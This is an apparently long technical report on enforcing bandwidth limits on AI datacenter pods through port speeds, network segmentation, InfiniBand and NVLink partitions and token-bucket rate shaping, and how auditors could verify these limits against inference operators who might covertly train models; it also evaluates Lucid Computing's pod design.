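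Newer equipment tends to have a higher minimum port speed. The ConnectX-7 can run at 1 Gb/s, but NVIDIA (2026) gives 25 Gb/s as the minimum for the ConnectX-8, which reaches 800 Gb/s only on InfiniBand. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Firmware Release Notes* list no speed below 100 Gb/s, although a driver manual from NVIDIA (2026) lists 25 Gb/s for the same model. The 800 Gb/s switch that the network equipment maker Cisco (2025) sells for AI clusters also has a minimum of 100 Gb/s.

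Both ends of a link must also support the same speed. A ConnectX-7 card on an ordinary SN5600 port can't go below 10 Gb/s, because only the switch's one small auxiliary port supports 1 Gb/s. Even 10 Gb/s may require new cabling, since NVIDIA notes that the switch uses adapters or splitter cables to reach its various speeds. A splitter cable divides one socket into several ports, so the SN5600's 64 sockets can become 256 ports. If the limit applies to each port, the auditor has to count all of them.

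InfiniBand doesn't offer much finer control. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 manual lists speeds down to a single lane at 2.5 Gb/s, a rate from the early 2000s, but the card's February 2026 firmware notes list nothing slower than EDR, which is 100 Gb/s over four lanes. Even if 2.5 Gb/s does work, 128 ports would signal at a combined 40 GB/s.

### Slow ports add up

Suppose that each of the 128 accelerators in a pod keeps one port to the rest of the cluster, and the operator caps them all at 10 Gb/s. A 400 Gb/s port would lose almost 98 percent of its speed. But the pod as a whole would still have:

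128 × 10 Gb/s = 1,280 Gb/s = 160 GB/s

That is more than the 131 GB/s that ordinary data-parallel training of Llama 3.1 405B needed in the earlier example. If the operator spread the traffic evenly over the ports, the cap need not slow training.

At 1 Gb/s per port, the pod would have 16 GB/s of bandwidth. Ordinary training would be about eight times slower, but the pod would still have about 1,200 times the 13.1 MB/s that low-communication training needed. A rack of 72 accelerators would also have far too much total bandwidth. At 10 Gb/s per port, the rack has 720 Gb/s, which is 720 times the 1 Gb/s that Lucid Computing allows it. At the ConnectX-8's minimum of 25 Gb/s per port, it has 1,800 times that limit.

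### Closing ports and leaving one open

Shutting ports works better, because a port that is down adds nothing to the total. In a GB300 rack, the accelerators can reach one another over NVLink, so the operator can shut all 72 compute-fabric ports and still serve models that fit in the rack. The rack's 36 front-end ports and 18 management ports are harder to shut, because every tray has to receive requests and administrators have to reach it. These ports can stay open if they connect only to the rack's own switches and those switches have a single slow port to the outside. An operator that wants a separate management network would need a second slow port, and the auditor would count both toward the limit.

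Pods made of ordinary eight-GPU servers need a different arrangement. Sixteen such servers hold 128 GPUs, but a model that spans several servers uses the compute fabric for traffic inside the pod. The operator therefore has to leave the servers' ports at full speed and shut the switch ports that lead out of the pod. This is possible only if the pod has its own switches. When pods share a switch, traffic can pass between them inside it, and port speeds don't prevent that.

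The SN5600's auxiliary port could serve as a 1 Gb/s uplink, which is too slow for ordinary training but, as the earlier table shows, fast enough for low-communication training.

Some equipment meant for management networks has slower ports. *Switch Port Attributes* lists a model with 48 copper ports that can run at 100 or 10 Mb/s. A 10 Mb/s uplink carries 1.25 MB/s, the top of the range that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose as a starting point, so a port setting can bring bandwidth down to a plausible limit if the cabling runs through this kind of switch. That rate is still ten times Scher and Thiergart's 125 KB/s, and an operator who exchanged compressed updates every 500 steps could use it to train Llama in about five months.

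None of these devices has a port speed setting below 10 Mb/s or between 10 and 100 Mb/s. Ethernet ports also run at the same speed in both directions, so capping the port speed can't set separate limits for incoming and outgoing traffic. Limits in those ranges, or different limits for each direction, require traffic shaping on the open uplink.

### Where the setting is stored

Cumulus Linux keeps an applied configuration, which is meant to be in force now, and a startup file, which it loads when the switch boots. According to NVIDIA's *Config Commands*, applying a change in version 5.8 and earlier did not save it to the startup file. Since version 5.9, the switch has saved changes automatically unless an administrator turns this off. On NVIDIA's InfiniBand switches, a separate save command overwrites the startup file.

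Administrators can also bypass both records with lower-level commands that act directly on the port. NVIDIA's *Interface Configuration and Management* describes two commands that shut a port and reopen it, and these changes disappear at the next reboot. An operator who set a cap this way could lose it by accident in a power cut. A dishonest operator could also lift a saved cap for a month and then reboot to restore it. An auditor who read only the startup file would miss the change, because that file shows what the switch will do after its next boot, not what it is doing now.

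On the server, the speed setting may exist only in the running driver, the software through which the operating system controls the network card. AMD's *Network Validation*, a guide for clusters of its accelerators, gives a one-line command that turns off negotiation and forces a card to 400 Gb/s. The same command with a lower speed would cap the card. A reboot normally removes the cap unless a startup script reapplies it.

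A setting in the card's firmware, its built-in software, lasts longer. NVIDIA provides a "speed rate mask", a list of permitted speeds that the card stores in permanent memory and loads after a reboot. Because the mask is stored on the card, it should survive a reinstall of the server's operating system. But an administrator can change it with the same tool that sets it. That tool labels the stored value "Next Boot", so a mask shown there may not be in force yet.

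### Supported and actual speed

Most equipment can report the speeds a port supports, the speeds its settings allow and the speed it is using. If a port supports 400 Gb/s but its settings allow only 10 and it is running at 10, the cap is working. Changing the settings could restore the other 390 Gb/s. An auditor can use this gap to identify which links need watching and how fast they could run in a violation, but the gap is not a sign of cheating, because every capped port has one.

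A link can be slow without any cap. In one example in *Switch Port Attributes*, a port is running at 1 Gb/s while its configured speed is "auto", which means nobody has limited it. The other end may be slow, or the cable may be faulty or of an older type. Replacing the cable or changing the other end could speed up such a link without any change to this switch's settings. The InfiniBand tool helps with diagnosis because, when an administrator queries a switch port, it also checks the speed and width against the port at the other end.

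A port's reported speed means little when its link is down. Oracle's *15.2 Control the InfiniBand Fabric*, a manual for older switches, shows a port with an active speed of 2.5 Gb/s per lane, although the port supports and allows 10. Its state is "Down", so it was carrying no data.

The opposite mismatch, a port running faster than its recorded cap, is more serious because the cap is not in force. The cause may be innocent, such as an InfiniBand link that has not yet renegotiated or a firmware mask that takes effect only after a reboot, or someone may have overridden the cap with a temporary command. The auditor can ask the operator to reset the link and then check whether the speed falls.

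The best result for an auditor is a low maximum supported speed, as on a copper management port, because no setting can raise it. However, the list of supported speeds also comes from the operator's equipment, and a firmware mask might hide some of them. Auditors should look up the model in the vendor's documentation, though this may not be conclusive, as the ConnectX-9 shows. They can also check the transceiver, the removable module that connects a port to an optical cable. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool reads out its part number, serial number and supported standards, which an inspector can compare with the label. A 400 Gb/s module is needlessly expensive for a port capped at 10 Gb/s, so the auditor might reasonably ask the operator to remove it.

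### What a cap costs the operator

A compliant operator leaves a lot of equipment idle. The compute-fabric ports of one GB300 rack add up to 57.6 Tb/s, which is more than an SN5600 switch can handle. How much the operator loses depends on what it wanted the equipment for. In a design for servers with up to eight GPUs, Cisco (2025) calls compute-network adapters optional for pure inference, but recommends at least 200 Gb/s per GPU for training and fine-tuning. An operator building a cluster only to serve models that fit on one such server could save money by leaving the adapters out. The auditor would then also have fewer ports to check. The owner of an existing cluster has already paid for the adapters, and loses the option of using the machines for training when user demand is low.

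Capped ports also interfere with routine maintenance. AMD's guide treats any reading below 400 Gb/s on the compute network as a failed test, because a slow port usually means a bad cable or a wrong setting. An operator under a cap would have to rewrite these tests, and its staff would have more trouble telling a faulty link from a deliberately slow one.

A cap on port speed also slows recovery from faults. A pod taking over from a failed one may first have to load Llama's 810 GB of weights, which takes at least 16 seconds over one 400 Gb/s port, 1.8 hours over a 1 Gb/s port and seven and a half days over a 10 Mb/s port. The operator can avoid most of this delay by storing weights inside each pod. Each server in Cisco's design has about 15 TB of local storage, enough for 18 models of that size. Loading a new model would still require an exception to the cap.

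A single uplink is also a single point of failure. Data centers normally have several paths out of a rack so that one bad cable doesn't interrupt service. With one path, even an unstable connection could take the whole pod offline, because Cumulus Linux by default disables a port that goes down and up five times in ten seconds, and an administrator then has to clear the fault by hand. The operator could keep a second port ready, but opening it in an emergency would look to the auditor like an attempt to evade the limit. If the spare port can only run at the same low speed, the two sides could agree to leave both open. The pod would then have at most twice the bandwidth, and the auditor could account for that when setting the limit.

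## Dividing the network: separate fabrics, virtual networks and access lists

A slow uplink limits a pod only if the pod has no other way to send data out. Operators close off other routes by segmentation, which means dividing a network so that machines in one part cannot reach those in another. Segmentation doesn't limit speed, so two servers on the same virtual network can still exchange data at the full speed of their ports. To limit a pod's bandwidth, operators need both segmentation, which forces everything that leaves the pod through one gateway, and a rate limit at that gateway.

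The servers that format replies for users have to sit outside the pod's gateway, because formatting adds too much data to each token. Cankaya puts it at about 250 bytes per token in a common streaming format. At that rate, a pod of 128 H100s generating 8,000 tokens per second with Llama 3.1 405B would send 2 MB/s, sixteen times Scher and Thiergart's limit of 125 KB/s. Without the formatting, the same tokens would take only 17 KB/s.

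### Access lists and virtual networks

Access lists are the weakest way to divide a network, because the pods stay on one connected network and only rules keep them apart. *YANG Data Model for Network Access Control Lists (ACLs)* (Jethanandani, Agarwal and colleagues, 2019) defines an access list as a user-ordered set of rules, each of which matches certain packets and specifies what to do with them. The switch typically compares a packet's source, destination and protocol with each rule from the top and applies the first one that matches. To separate two pods, an administrator adds a rule that drops packets sent from one pod's addresses to the other's.

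Access lists are easy to get wrong. A broad "permit" rule cancels the rule that separates the pods if it comes earlier in the list, and a rule written for older internet addresses (IPv4) doesn't affect packets that use the newer ones (IPv6). Some switches drop a packet that matches no rule, while others forward it. The US National Security Agency's *Network Infrastructure Security Guide* recommends denying everything by default and permitting exceptions. Even with a correct list, data can still travel between the pods through a third server if both may reach it and it passes data along.

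A virtual local area network (VLAN) makes one Ethernet switch behave like several. The administrator gives each port a VLAN number, and the switch delivers data only between ports with the same number. Links between switches, called trunks, carry many VLANs at once. Each packet's header includes its VLAN number so that the next switch can keep the VLANs apart. If the administrator gives a port the wrong number, the server connected to it joins another pod's network. Many switches can also route packets between VLANs, and will do so if they are given an address in each. The NSA notes that the switches themselves may need access lists to restrict this.

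New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, forbids government bodies from using VLANs to separate a classified network from an unclassified one. It also bans trunks on switches that handle VLANs from different security domains. These rules mainly guard against mistakes and intruders, but an auditor also has to consider an operator who deliberately changes the VLAN numbers assigned to the ports.

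Large clusters usually route their traffic and divide it with virtual routing and forwarding (VRF), which gives one switch several routing tables. The switch looks up each packet's destination only in the table assigned to the port where the packet arrived, and drops the packet if that table has no route. VXLAN (virtual extensible LAN) extends these divisions across a whole building. The first switch wraps the packet in an outer packet with a network number, the switches in between read only the outer addresses, and the last switch unwraps the original and delivers it within the network that has that number.

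The usual way to rejoin two VRFs is to copy routes from one table into the other, which engineers call route leaking. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation*, a guide to its cluster-management software NICo, explains that VRFs are isolated by default and that users can connect them by leaking routes or by "peering" two virtual networks with one request. A leaked route is not by itself a sign of cheating, since NVIDIA leaks routes from the management network to the customer's own network in its reference design for the GB200. The auditor has to trace where the route leads, and can use software that proves whether two parts of the network can reach each other.

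Vendors compete to make these divisions easy to change. Netris, which sells network automation software, announced in April 2026 that one controller could configure the VXLAN segments on all of a cluster's Ethernet switches and DPUs and assign as little as a single GPU to a customer. The company promotes this as a way to move GPUs between training and inference as demand changes. Cloud providers want this flexibility, but it is a problem for auditors because one command or one error can change the boundaries of many pods.

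### InfiniBand partitions

InfiniBand's counterparts to VLANs are called partitions, and the network cards help to enforce them. Every ordinary packet carries a 16-bit partition key. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the last marks the sender as a full or limited member. According to NVIDIA's security guide for InfiniBand, the receiver's card or the neighboring switch discards a packet if the fifteen bits match no key in its table, or if sender and receiver are both limited members. The IETF's *InfiniBand Partitioning* requires this check in cards but makes it optional in switches, so an auditor should find out whether the operator has enabled it in both.

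In a cluster of pods, each pod can have its own partition, with all its machines as full members. A shared partition can contain every pod as a limited member and the gateway as a full member, so that pods can reach the gateway but not one another.

NVIDIA's *Partitioning*, a manual page for its InfiniBand management software, explains that the software creates a default partition and makes every server's port a full member of it. While that remains so, all servers can reach one another, whatever other partitions the administrator defines. The subnet manager also gives every port full membership if the file that defines the partitions is missing or unreadable, although NVIDIA's software prevents administrators from deleting or editing the file by hand. Giving two pods the same key by mistake merges them into one partition. NICo has a safer default on Ethernet. If a server's configuration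 is unknown, its DPU keeps the server on an administrative network, away from customers' traffic.

Partition keys also don't apply to the packets that the subnet manager uses to configure the network. These packets hold at most 256 bytes each, so they would hardly matter under an ordinary security policy, but they might under a limit of 125 KB/s, which 500 of them a second would use up. NVIDIA offers a firewall in the card's firmware that stops a server from sending or receiving these packets.

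A separate management key protects the partition tables. A card or switch ignores any change that arrives without the right key, which stops a customer who rents a server from joining someone else's partition. This doesn't restrain the operator, because the operator's subnet manager issues the keys.

### Partitions inside a rack

If a pod is to be smaller than a rack, the administrator must separately divide NVLink, the fast link inside the rack. According to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*, all 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack start out in one partition and can communicate with one another. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* describes how to split them: the administrator logs in to the lead NVLink switch, deletes the default partition, creates two new ones, and assigns the GPUs one command at a time. After 72 of these commands, each partition has 36 GPUs. The control software on the NVLink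 switches assigns each link to only one partition, so no link carries traffic between the halves.

Reversing the split is equally simple, but it disrupts running workloads. NVIDIA advises a maintenance window, and the GPUs keep reporting their old partition until someone resets them or reboots the trays. An auditor could notice a half-finished change by comparing the switch's list with the GPUs' reports.

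An NVLink partition can't extend beyond the rack's own NVLink network, so the worst configuration error turns two pods of 36 GPUs into one of 72, whereas an error in the InfiniBand defaults could join every pod in the building. NVIDIA also warns that NVLink partitions don't separate the other networks. In a GB300 rack, the two halves could still exchange data over the compute fabric at 100 GB/s per GPU.

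### Optical switches and separate cables

An optical circuit switch uses small movable mirrors to direct light from one fiber into another. It doesn't read packets, so data can't pass between two groups of chips, whatever its address, tag or key, unless the mirrors connect their fibers. This division is physical, but software can change it in well under a second by moving the mirrors, so over time the separation is only as reliable as that software. One wrong entry in the controller's map can join two groups, either directly or through a third group linked to both, and a camera in the room wouldn't reveal the error.

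Google uses optical circuit switches to join cubes of 64 TPUs, its AI chips, into much larger systems. The same switches could instead isolate each cube as a 64-chip pod. Cankaya points out that a fully joined system can exceed 9,000 chips, enough to complete a leading-edge training run without any traffic leaving the system.

The strongest division is a separate set of switches for each pod, with no cable between the sets. No packet can cross between pods, whatever the settings, and someone has to enter the building to change that. For a pod of 128 H100s, the expense is limited because one SN5600 switch is enough. Its 64 sockets can serve as 128 ports of 400 Gb/s, one for each GPU, which leaves only the slow auxiliary port for an uplink. But in existing clusters, a server's GPUs often connect to several switches, each shared with many other servers, so the operator would have to move a lot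 of cables.

This division can fail if someone forgets to remove a cable connecting two pods. It can also fail if a server has a network card in each pod, which is harder to spot because the server can forward data between them even though no switch connects them. The NSA calls such a link between two areas of a network a backdoor connection, and advises administrators to check every interface of every device for one.

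### Every network that joins the pods

Equipment makers already recommend separating networks by function. Cisco's design for GB300 racks has one network for compute, a second for storage and management traffic, and a third for out-of-band management. Nokia (2026) also keeps the compute fabric separate but combines the front end with storage. Each of these networks normally reaches every rack, so separating compute from storage does not separate one pod from another. If an operator shuts down the compute fabric, the pods can still communicate over the other networks.

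Storage is the most serious alternative path. NVIDIA's GB200 design gives each group of eight racks sixteen 800 Gb/s links to shared storage, for a total of 1.6 TB/s, or about 200 GB/s per rack. Ordinary training of Llama 3.1 405B needed 131 GB/s per pod. Each pod could write its gradients to a shared file system and read the other pods' gradients from it. An access list that blocked packets between pods would not stop this, because every packet would go to or from a storage server.

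The operator could keep storage inside each pod, or put shared storage on the far side of the uplink so that its traffic counts toward the limit. It could also give pods fast storage that they can read but not write. This would make loading models easier, but somebody outside the pods would have to control what goes into it. Otherwise, the operator could use it to distribute new weights from a training run.

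The management network is slower but harder to close, since administrators need it to reach every device. In the GB200 design and NVIDIA's newer one, only a virtual network separates it from storage traffic on the shared Ethernet switches. A tray's management port connects to a small controller rather than to the GPUs. That controller may well pass data on slowly, but even a thousandth of the port's speed would use up the whole limit.

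Pods could also communicate by radio, without a cable. Scher and Thiergart point out that a hidden radio device as fast as a 5G phone, at about 500 Mb/s, or 500 times their limit, might be enough for a pod to join a distributed training run. They suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal shell that blocks radio signals. Switch settings can't block a hidden radio, so even a perfectly divided network needs some physical inspection.

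### How large a pod should be

All of these methods require deciding where one pod ends and the next begins. That decision probably matters more than the choice of method, because a larger pod serves models more efficiently but can also do more training without using its uplink. The table compares the 128-H100 pod in Scher and Thiergart's example with a single GB300 rack.

| | 128 H100s in 16 servers | One GB300 rack |
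|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 128 | 72 |
| GPU memory | About 10 TB | About 21 TB |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second | About 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | About 1.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| Bandwidth among servers or trays, each way | 6.4 TB/s over the compute fabric | About 65 TB/s over NVLink |
| Where the pod ends | At switches, which other pods may share | At the rack's network ports |

The rack has fewer GPUs but about 1.4 times the computing power and twice the memory. The NVLink figure is half of the 130 TB/s that NVIDIA advertises for the GB200 rack because NVIDIA counts both directions. The last row is probably the most valuable to an auditor. The operator can create a physical boundary by disconnecting the rack's compute fabric altogether, while the H100 pod's boundary is only a setting unless the pod has its own switches.

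Current serving systems can be larger than either pod. According to figures Cankaya quotes, the Chinese company DeepSeek served its V3 and R1 models with units of four servers to read prompts and units of 18 servers to write replies. With eight GPUs per server, one unit of each kind takes a total of 176 GPUs. *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Inference Serving Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026), an IETF draft, gives the example of experts spread over 96 GPUs in 12 servers.

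Such a unit can't span a slow uplink. DeepSeek-R1 represents a token by 7,168 numbers between layers, and 58 of its layers contain experts. If each of those layers had to send the token to one expert in another pod, at one byte per number, the transfers would total about 416 KB. At 125 KB/s, that takes more than three seconds per token, not counting the results sent back.

Newer hardware makes such wide units less necessary. DeepSeek's 176 GPUs were H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with about 14 TB of memory in total. A GB300 rack has about 50% more. At one byte each, the precision DeepSeek designed the model for, R1's weights take up about 671 GB and would fit on one of the rack's 18 trays. The other trays could hold more copies of the experts and the users' intermediate data. A rack-sized pod therefore suits models of this size reasonably well, while DeepSeek would have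 to redesign its serving system to fit the older 128-GPU pod.

The edge of the rack may not remain a convenient boundary. Cankaya expects the number of GPUs that share copper NVLink connections to grow from 72 to 576. Even if the new chips were no faster than those in a GB200 rack, 576 of them could complete the training planned for Marin's 535-billion-parameter model in about four months without using an uplink. An auditor would want to divide such a system into smaller pods, and the operator could do that only with NVLink partitions, which are settings. Scher and Thiergart also suggest reducing the pod size when an operator's serving software becomes more efficient.

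### Separate pools for reading and writing

Many operators now run the two stages of inference on separate pools of machines. The first stage, prefill, reads the prompt. It processes many tokens at once and is limited mostly by how fast the chip can do arithmetic. The second stage, decode, writes the reply. It produces one token at a time for each user and is limited mostly by how fast the chip can read its memory. Separate pools stop the two stages from interfering and let the operator size each pool for demand, but the key-value cache then has to cross the network from the prefill pool to the decode pool.

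Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers. For every token, each layer stores eight "keys" and eight "values" of 128 numbers each, at two bytes per number:

126 × 16 × 128 × 2 bytes ≈ 516 KB per token

A prefill pod of 128 H100s reads about 40,000 tokens per second, by Scher and Thiergart's estimate, so it would have to send about 20 GB/s, roughly 165,000 times the 125 KB/s limit. The cache for one prompt of 10,000 tokens would take more than eleven hours to cross the uplink.

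The limit cannot be raised to make room for cache traffic, because 20 GB/s is about 1,600 times what low-communication training of the same model needs. An auditor who saw a steady 20 GB/s between two pods could not tell from the rate whether it was cache or gradients.

Even models with small caches can produce heavy traffic. DeepSeek-R1 compresses its cache to 576 numbers per layer, or about 70 KB per token over its 61 layers. But DeepSeek's prefill servers each took in about 73,700 tokens per second on average, so a unit of four servers could still produce up to about 20 GB/s. The real figure is probably lower, because the token count includes text that the system had already processed and stored. For large deployments, Calabria and colleagues expect a sustained flow of several terabytes per second between the pools, and one of their layouts deliberately puts the pools in different pods.

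The pools can share a pod, though. At DeepSeek's ratio of four prefill servers to 18 decode servers, a GB300 rack would use three or four trays for prefill and the rest for decode. The cache would then travel over NVLink instead of the uplink. An operator can also run both jobs on the same chips, as operators usually did before they split the pools, with some loss of speed.

Confining the pools to a pod makes the cluster less flexible. If many users suddenly submit long documents, a pod can't borrow prefill machines from its neighbors. Pods can't share stored caches either. Many requests begin with the same long instructions, and operators save work by sending those requests to machines that already hold the cache for that text. A router outside the pods could still do this by choosing the right pod, but one that distributed requests at random would lose much of the saving.

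Some operators also want different chips for the two jobs, with fast arithmetic for prefill and fast memory for decode. Calabria and colleagues describe a layout that puts the two kinds in separate locations. A fast one-way link from prefill to decode, with a slow link for the return, could accommodate this layout. Scher and Thiergart mention a similar one-way arrangement for a model whose layers are spread over several groups of chips, since inference sends data forward through the layers while training also has to send gradients back. They expect this to require custom network equipment.

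One-way links would need careful placement. Three pods joined in a ring by one-way links could average their gradients by passing them around it. Even a single link would help with reinforcement learning, because a trainer in the "prefill" pod could send new weights over the fast link and receive the "decode" pod's attempts over the slow one. Treating the two racks as one pod with one slow uplink would be safer, but that pod would have about twice the computing power available for training.

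## Rate shaping

Once segmentation routes all of a pod's outside traffic through a single gateway, a rate limiter there can hold that traffic to the agreed limit. Ports support only a few standard speeds, but a rate limiter can enforce almost any average rate, and a different one in each direction. The port still signals at full speed while the switch or network card delays or drops some packets, so that fewer bytes get through per second.

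### How a token bucket works

Most rate limiters use an algorithm called a token bucket. Its tokens are credits for sending data and have nothing to do with the tokens of text that a model reads and writes. The administrator chooses two numbers: the rate *r* at which credits flow into the bucket, and the burst size *b*, which is the most the bucket can hold. To send a packet, the device must remove as many bytes of credit as the packet contains. Credits that arrive when the bucket is full don't count, so a pod that stays silent all day can save up no more than *b*. In any period of *t* seconds, the most that can pass is:

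b + r × t

Cisco works through an example with a rate of 1,000 bytes per second and a burst size of 1,000 bytes. The bucket starts full, and a 450-byte packet passes, leaving 550 bytes of credit. A quarter of a second later the bucket has gained 250 bytes and holds 800, too little for the 900-byte packet that arrives then. A policer drops this packet or lets it through with a mark that lowers its priority. A shaper queues it and sends it a tenth of a second later, when the bucket has gained the missing 100 bytes. An auditor has to check which action a policer is set to take, because marking packets does not limit the traffic rate.

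An exercise in Bonaventure's *Token bucket in shaping mode* helps show the difference between shaping and policing. Five packets of 1,000 bits arrive five milliseconds apart at a bucket that gains 100 bits per millisecond and holds 1,000. A shaper sends all five packets ten milliseconds apart, so the last leaves 20 milliseconds after it arrives. A policer with the same settings would pass the first, third and fifth packets immediately and drop the other two.

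Neither device lets more through than the formula allows, but a policer can push a program's average rate well below the limit. Most programs send data with TCP, a protocol that resends lost packets and treats each loss as a sign of congestion. Under a policer, TCP repeatedly slows down and speeds up again. A shaper avoids most of these losses but uses memory and adds delay. One of Cisco's sample queues holds 64 packets. If each packet were 1,500 bytes, a full queue would take 0.8 seconds to drain at 125 KB/s. If a pod kept sending too fast, the queue would overflow and the shaper would drop packets too.

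A shaper works only on traffic leaving a port, while a policer can often work on incoming traffic as well. Limiting an uplink in both directions therefore requires a shaper at each end, or a shaper and a policer at the same end.

### Bursts and averaging periods

The effect of a 125 MB/s limit depends on the averaging period, which the two sides must agree on. Lucid Computing proposes this rate for each pod, averaged over 60 seconds, which permits 7.5 GB at once. A 400 Gb/s port could send that much in 0.15 seconds and then send nothing for the rest of the minute. With an averaging period of an hour, the pod could send 450 GB at once. If the limiter counts bytes in fixed one-minute windows, a pod could send 7.5 GB at the end of one window and another 7.5 GB at the start of the next. A token bucket with a burst size of 7.5 GB also allows 15 GB in any minute that starts with a full bucket.

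Ordinary shapers use much shorter periods. Cisco's shapers refill the bucket every 10 to 125 milliseconds. At 125 MB/s, even the longest interval allows a burst of only about 16 MB. According to an older Cisco manual, the average holds only over whole intervals, and traffic can be arbitrarily fast within one.

Averaging the rate limit over a longer period does not raise the total data a pod can send, so it barely speeds up a training run. An operator training Llama 3.1 405B with DiLoCo and hundredfold compression would send 8.1 GB about every ten minutes. Each exchange would take 65 seconds at a steady 125 MB/s, or about five seconds if the pod could send 7.5 GB at once. The burst would save at most about a tenth of the training time, and nothing if the chips kept computing during the exchange.

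Bursts are a bigger problem for monitoring than for a hard limit, which doesn't depend on sampling. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor sampled traffic only every 15 seconds, so an operator could avoid its 1 MB/s alert by sending bursts between samples, until their total volume set off the hourly alert. They found that counting traffic volume was more reliable than watching momentary rates.

A modest burst size reduces delays for users. At a strict 125 KB/s, a document of 100,000 tokens, at two bytes per token, takes 1.6 seconds to enter a pod. A bucket that held 1 MB would let the document in at once, and an occasional extra megabyte would not help anyone train a large model.

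### Switches, network cards and DPUs

A switch is the natural place for a pod-wide limit because all of the pod's traffic can pass through one of its ports. In Cisco's examples, routers police one stream to 8 kb/s and shape another to 3.3 Mb/s, so very low rates are possible in principle. Switches built for 800 Gb/s ports may have a higher minimum rate, so an auditor should test the specific model. Cisco also describes nested policies, in which a parent policy limits the total rate and child policies divide it. A gateway could use a nested policy to send replies to users ahead of logs and other routine data without raising the total.

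A limit set on a network card applies only to that card's server. If the operator split Lucid Computing's 1 Gb/s evenly among a rack's 18 trays, each would get 56 Mb/s, and a busy tray could not use an idle tray's share. The 125 KB/s that Scher and Thiergart suggest would come to about 7 KB/s per tray, or fewer than five full-sized packets a second. The advantage of limiting at the card is that excess data waits in the server's memory instead of entering the network.

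A DPU also limits one tray at a time, but its own processor can hold the setting. NVIDIA's *QoS Configuration* gives a one-line command for the DPU that limits the server's main network interface to 1,000 Mb/s. NVIDIA explains that when the card is in "SmartNIC mode", the DPU side controls the server's rate limits. Another command can put several virtual interfaces under a shared cap, 2,000 MB/s in NVIDIA's example.

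These commands limit only what the server transmits. A storage server outside the pod could still send data in at full speed, so the operator would need another limiter for incoming traffic, probably on the switch.

### Networks that must not lose packets

Rate limits are harder to apply to the compute fabric. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B over Ethernet with RoCE and smaller models over InfiniBand. Both networks let a network card write directly into another server's memory. Many such cards recover badly from a lost packet, often by resending everything that came after it, so operators usually configure these networks to avoid losses. An Ethernet switch sends its neighbor a pause signal when its buffer is filling up, while an InfiniBand device sends data only after the receiver has signaled that it has room.

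A policer on such a network would cause repeated resending and could push useful traffic far below the limit. With a shaper, the queue fills, the switch sends pause signals to its neighbors, and the pauses spread back toward the servers. Each pause stops a whole class of traffic on a link, so it can delay data moving between two servers inside the pod, even though that data doesn't use the uplink.

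The simplest remedy is to keep the lossless network inside the pod and carry requests and replies over TCP. A GB300 rack with its compute-fabric ports shut already works this way. A pod made of eight-GPU servers needs a gateway that separates the two kinds of network.

### Lucid Computing's design

Lucid Computing's 2026 design combines a rate limit with a router that assigns users' requests to pods at random. It is meant to stop operators from pre-training models much larger than the ones their pods serve. In the main example, a pod is one GB200 rack with 72 GPUs, and it serves a model with six trillion parameters, the company's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Fable. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 6 TB of the rack's 13.5 TB of GPU memory and leave the rest for users' intermediate data.

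Lucid Computing based the cap on the heaviest legitimate load it could model. It assumed the rack can perform 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second and that serving uses half of this. Reading a token takes two operations for each of the 400 billion parameters in use, so the rack reads about 450,000 tokens per second. At four bytes per token, plain text comes to 1.8 MB/s, or 5 to 6 MB/s with encryption and web formatting. Images need more bytes for the same number of tokens and could raise the total to 60 MB/s. Outgoing text needs 1 to 2 MB/s, though a pod that returns long lists of numbers ("embeddings") might send 10 MB/s. The company roughly doubled the largest of these figures to get a cap of 125 MB/s, or 1 Gb/s, in each direction.

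All requests go through the router, which sends each to one of at least 100 pods at random. Pods cannot contact one another directly. This hinders pipeline training, in which each pod has to pass its results to one that holds the next slice of the model. Replies go back to the sender, so a program outside the pods can easily collect results. But it has to keep resending them until the router picks the right pod, and every miss uses some of the receiving pod's capped bandwidth.

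The router also makes serving less efficient. A user's next message usually goes to a different pod, so every request has to include the whole conversation so far, which the new pod has to read. Lucid Computing suggests that an overloaded pod could leave the pool for about ten seconds. The auditor would have to limit how many pods could leave at once, because an operator could otherwise steer data to chosen pods by withdrawing all the others.

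Pods are allowed to run only inference. To search the web or run code, a model sends out a structured instruction, a program outside the pod does the work, and the result comes back through the router as a new request. Lucid Computing calls this restriction the heaviest burden on developers. It expects modest changes for ordinary text generation but much more disruption for researchers who debug their code interactively or need direct access to data.

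### The estimated slowdown

Lucid Computing estimates that training a 60-trillion-parameter model in these pods would take at least 350 times as long as on an unrestricted network, with central estimates of 1,000 to 10,000 times. Nobody has tested these estimates, and the company had not yet built the design or tried to defeat it when it published them. Anthropic's Claude, an AI system, produced the analysis behind the estimates. Lucid sells verification technology.

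The model is simple enough to check by hand. Training needs about eight bytes of memory per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer's records, or 480 TB in all. A pod has 30.5 TB of fast memory if the operator uses the CPUs' memory as well as the GPUs', so one copy of the model fills 16 pods. Without limits, each pod would contribute 12,000 tokens per second. Every token crosses 15 boundaries between pods on the way forward and 15 on the way back, and each crossing takes 16,384 numbers of two bytes. Only one pod in 16 holds the slice that a given payload needs, so delivery takes 16 attempts on average. The slowdown is then:

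12,000 × 30 × 32,768 bytes × 16 ÷ 125 million bytes per second ≈ 1,500

If the operator could compress the activations fourfold, the slowdown would fall to about 370, which sets the floor. With GPU memory alone, a copy would fill 36 pods, and the slowdown would be about 7,800, or nearly 2,000 with compression. Ordinary training would have a far larger slowdown of 10,000 to 100,000. In each step, every pod would compute for about nine seconds and then spend more than seven hours exchanging 3.3 TB of gradients.

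On an unrestricted network, Lucid Computing's reference run of 40 trillion tokens would occupy about 440 racks for three months. If the run were slowed by a factor of 370, it would take about four years on 10,000 racks, or 720,000 GPUs.

The assumed computing speed is probably twice what it should be. NVIDIA lists 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at 8-bit precision for both the GB200 and GB300 racks, and notes for the GB300 that this figure assumes sparsity, a technique that skips weights set to zero. Large training runs rarely use sparsity. Without it, the research firm SemiAnalysis lists 5 × 10¹⁵ for each GPU, which gives half of NVIDIA's figure per rack. Slower chips lose less by waiting for the network, so every slowdown in the model would halve, and the floor would be about 185. The legitimate serving load would also halve, so a cap of 0.5 Gb/s would restore the original figures.

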